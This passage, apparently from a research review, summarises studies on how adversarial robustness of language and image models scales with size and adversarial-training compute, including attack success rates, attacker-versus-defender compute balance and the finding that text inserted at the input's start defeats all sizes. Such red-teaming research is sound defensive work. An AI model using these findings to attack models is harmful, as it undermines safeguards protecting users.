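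Adversarial training helped models of every size. In each round, Howe and colleagues attacked 200 examples and trained on a mixture of clean and attacked ones. On several tasks, the attack success rate on held-out data fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds, and below 5% with further rounds. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but more computation overall, because each round uses more computation in a larger model. The need for fewer rounds matches the formula for images, in which a larger network needs less data to reach the same loss.

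Larger models were also more robust when the attacker added the text in a slightly different place than in training. When the text came at the start of the input, no model of any size was reliably robust.

Howe and colleagues also compared how much computation the attacker and defender need. For a model of fixed size, if the defender doubles the computation used for adversarial training, the attacker can keep the same success rate by less than doubling its own, so the attacker gains if both double. But larger models took more computation to attack for a given amount of defence, and by extrapolating this trend they suggest that the defender could eventually gain the advantage. Their defence also used a fairly inefficient method of finding attacked examples, and a better one might change the balance.

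In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) reanalysed the public data from these experiments with a method he had registered in advance, so the results could not influence his choice of analysis. Across eight models with up to 2.6 billion weights, the computation needed to bring the attack success rate on the spam task down to 10% grew as the 0.60 power of model size (95% interval 0.42 to 0.78). A model ten times as large therefore needs about four times as much computation for adversarial training, but only about 40% as many training examples.

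Pretraining used the same amount of text for all these models, so its compute grew in proportion to model size. The compute needed for robustness fell from about 0.3% of pretraining compute for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest. The absolute amount still rose with model size, which is compatible with Howe and colleagues' finding that larger models need more compute.

The exponents for three other tasks were between 0.35 and 0.49, though the interval for one was too wide to draw a firm conclusion. Training against a weaker attack, which adds random text, never reduced the stronger attack's success rate to 10% at any model size. The exponent therefore applies to one training method and one target, not to robustness in general.

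The main weakness is that the training recipe changed with model size. The smallest model trained for 60 rounds, with an attack that grew stronger slowly, while the largest trained for only five. Canale notes that this probably inflates the cost for small models and makes the exponent too low. The four smallest models shared one recipe, but their exponent could lie anywhere from −0.37 to 0.87. Each size had only two runs, and there was weak evidence that costs rose faster among the largest models.

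### Size without adversarial training

Larger models can also become less sensitive to altered inputs without any adversarial training, but studies of this measure a different kind of robustness. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 image models on changes such as shifted colours, overlaid shapes and artistic styles. The changes could be large and plainly visible, and none used the model's gradients.

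A tenfold increase in model size was associated with a drop of 13.4 points in the attack success rate, and a tenfold increase in training data with a drop of 3.2 points. Larger models also tended to have more training data (correlation 0.59). After adjusting for this, Zimmerli and colleagues attribute 12.5 points to size and only 0.5 to data. The models also differed in architecture, training method and data quality, so even the adjusted figures don't isolate the effect of size. The figures also don't measure the effect of worst-case changes.

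Studies of existing language models also give mixed results. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) compared versions of Qwen 2.5 with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion weights and found that the benefit of size depended on the type of attack. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) instead varied the computation used for each answer. Among models that answer questions about images, extra computation did little against a strong attack for a model with only light adversarial training. When the attack budget was 16/255, it helped that model noticeably and even helped models with no adversarial training.
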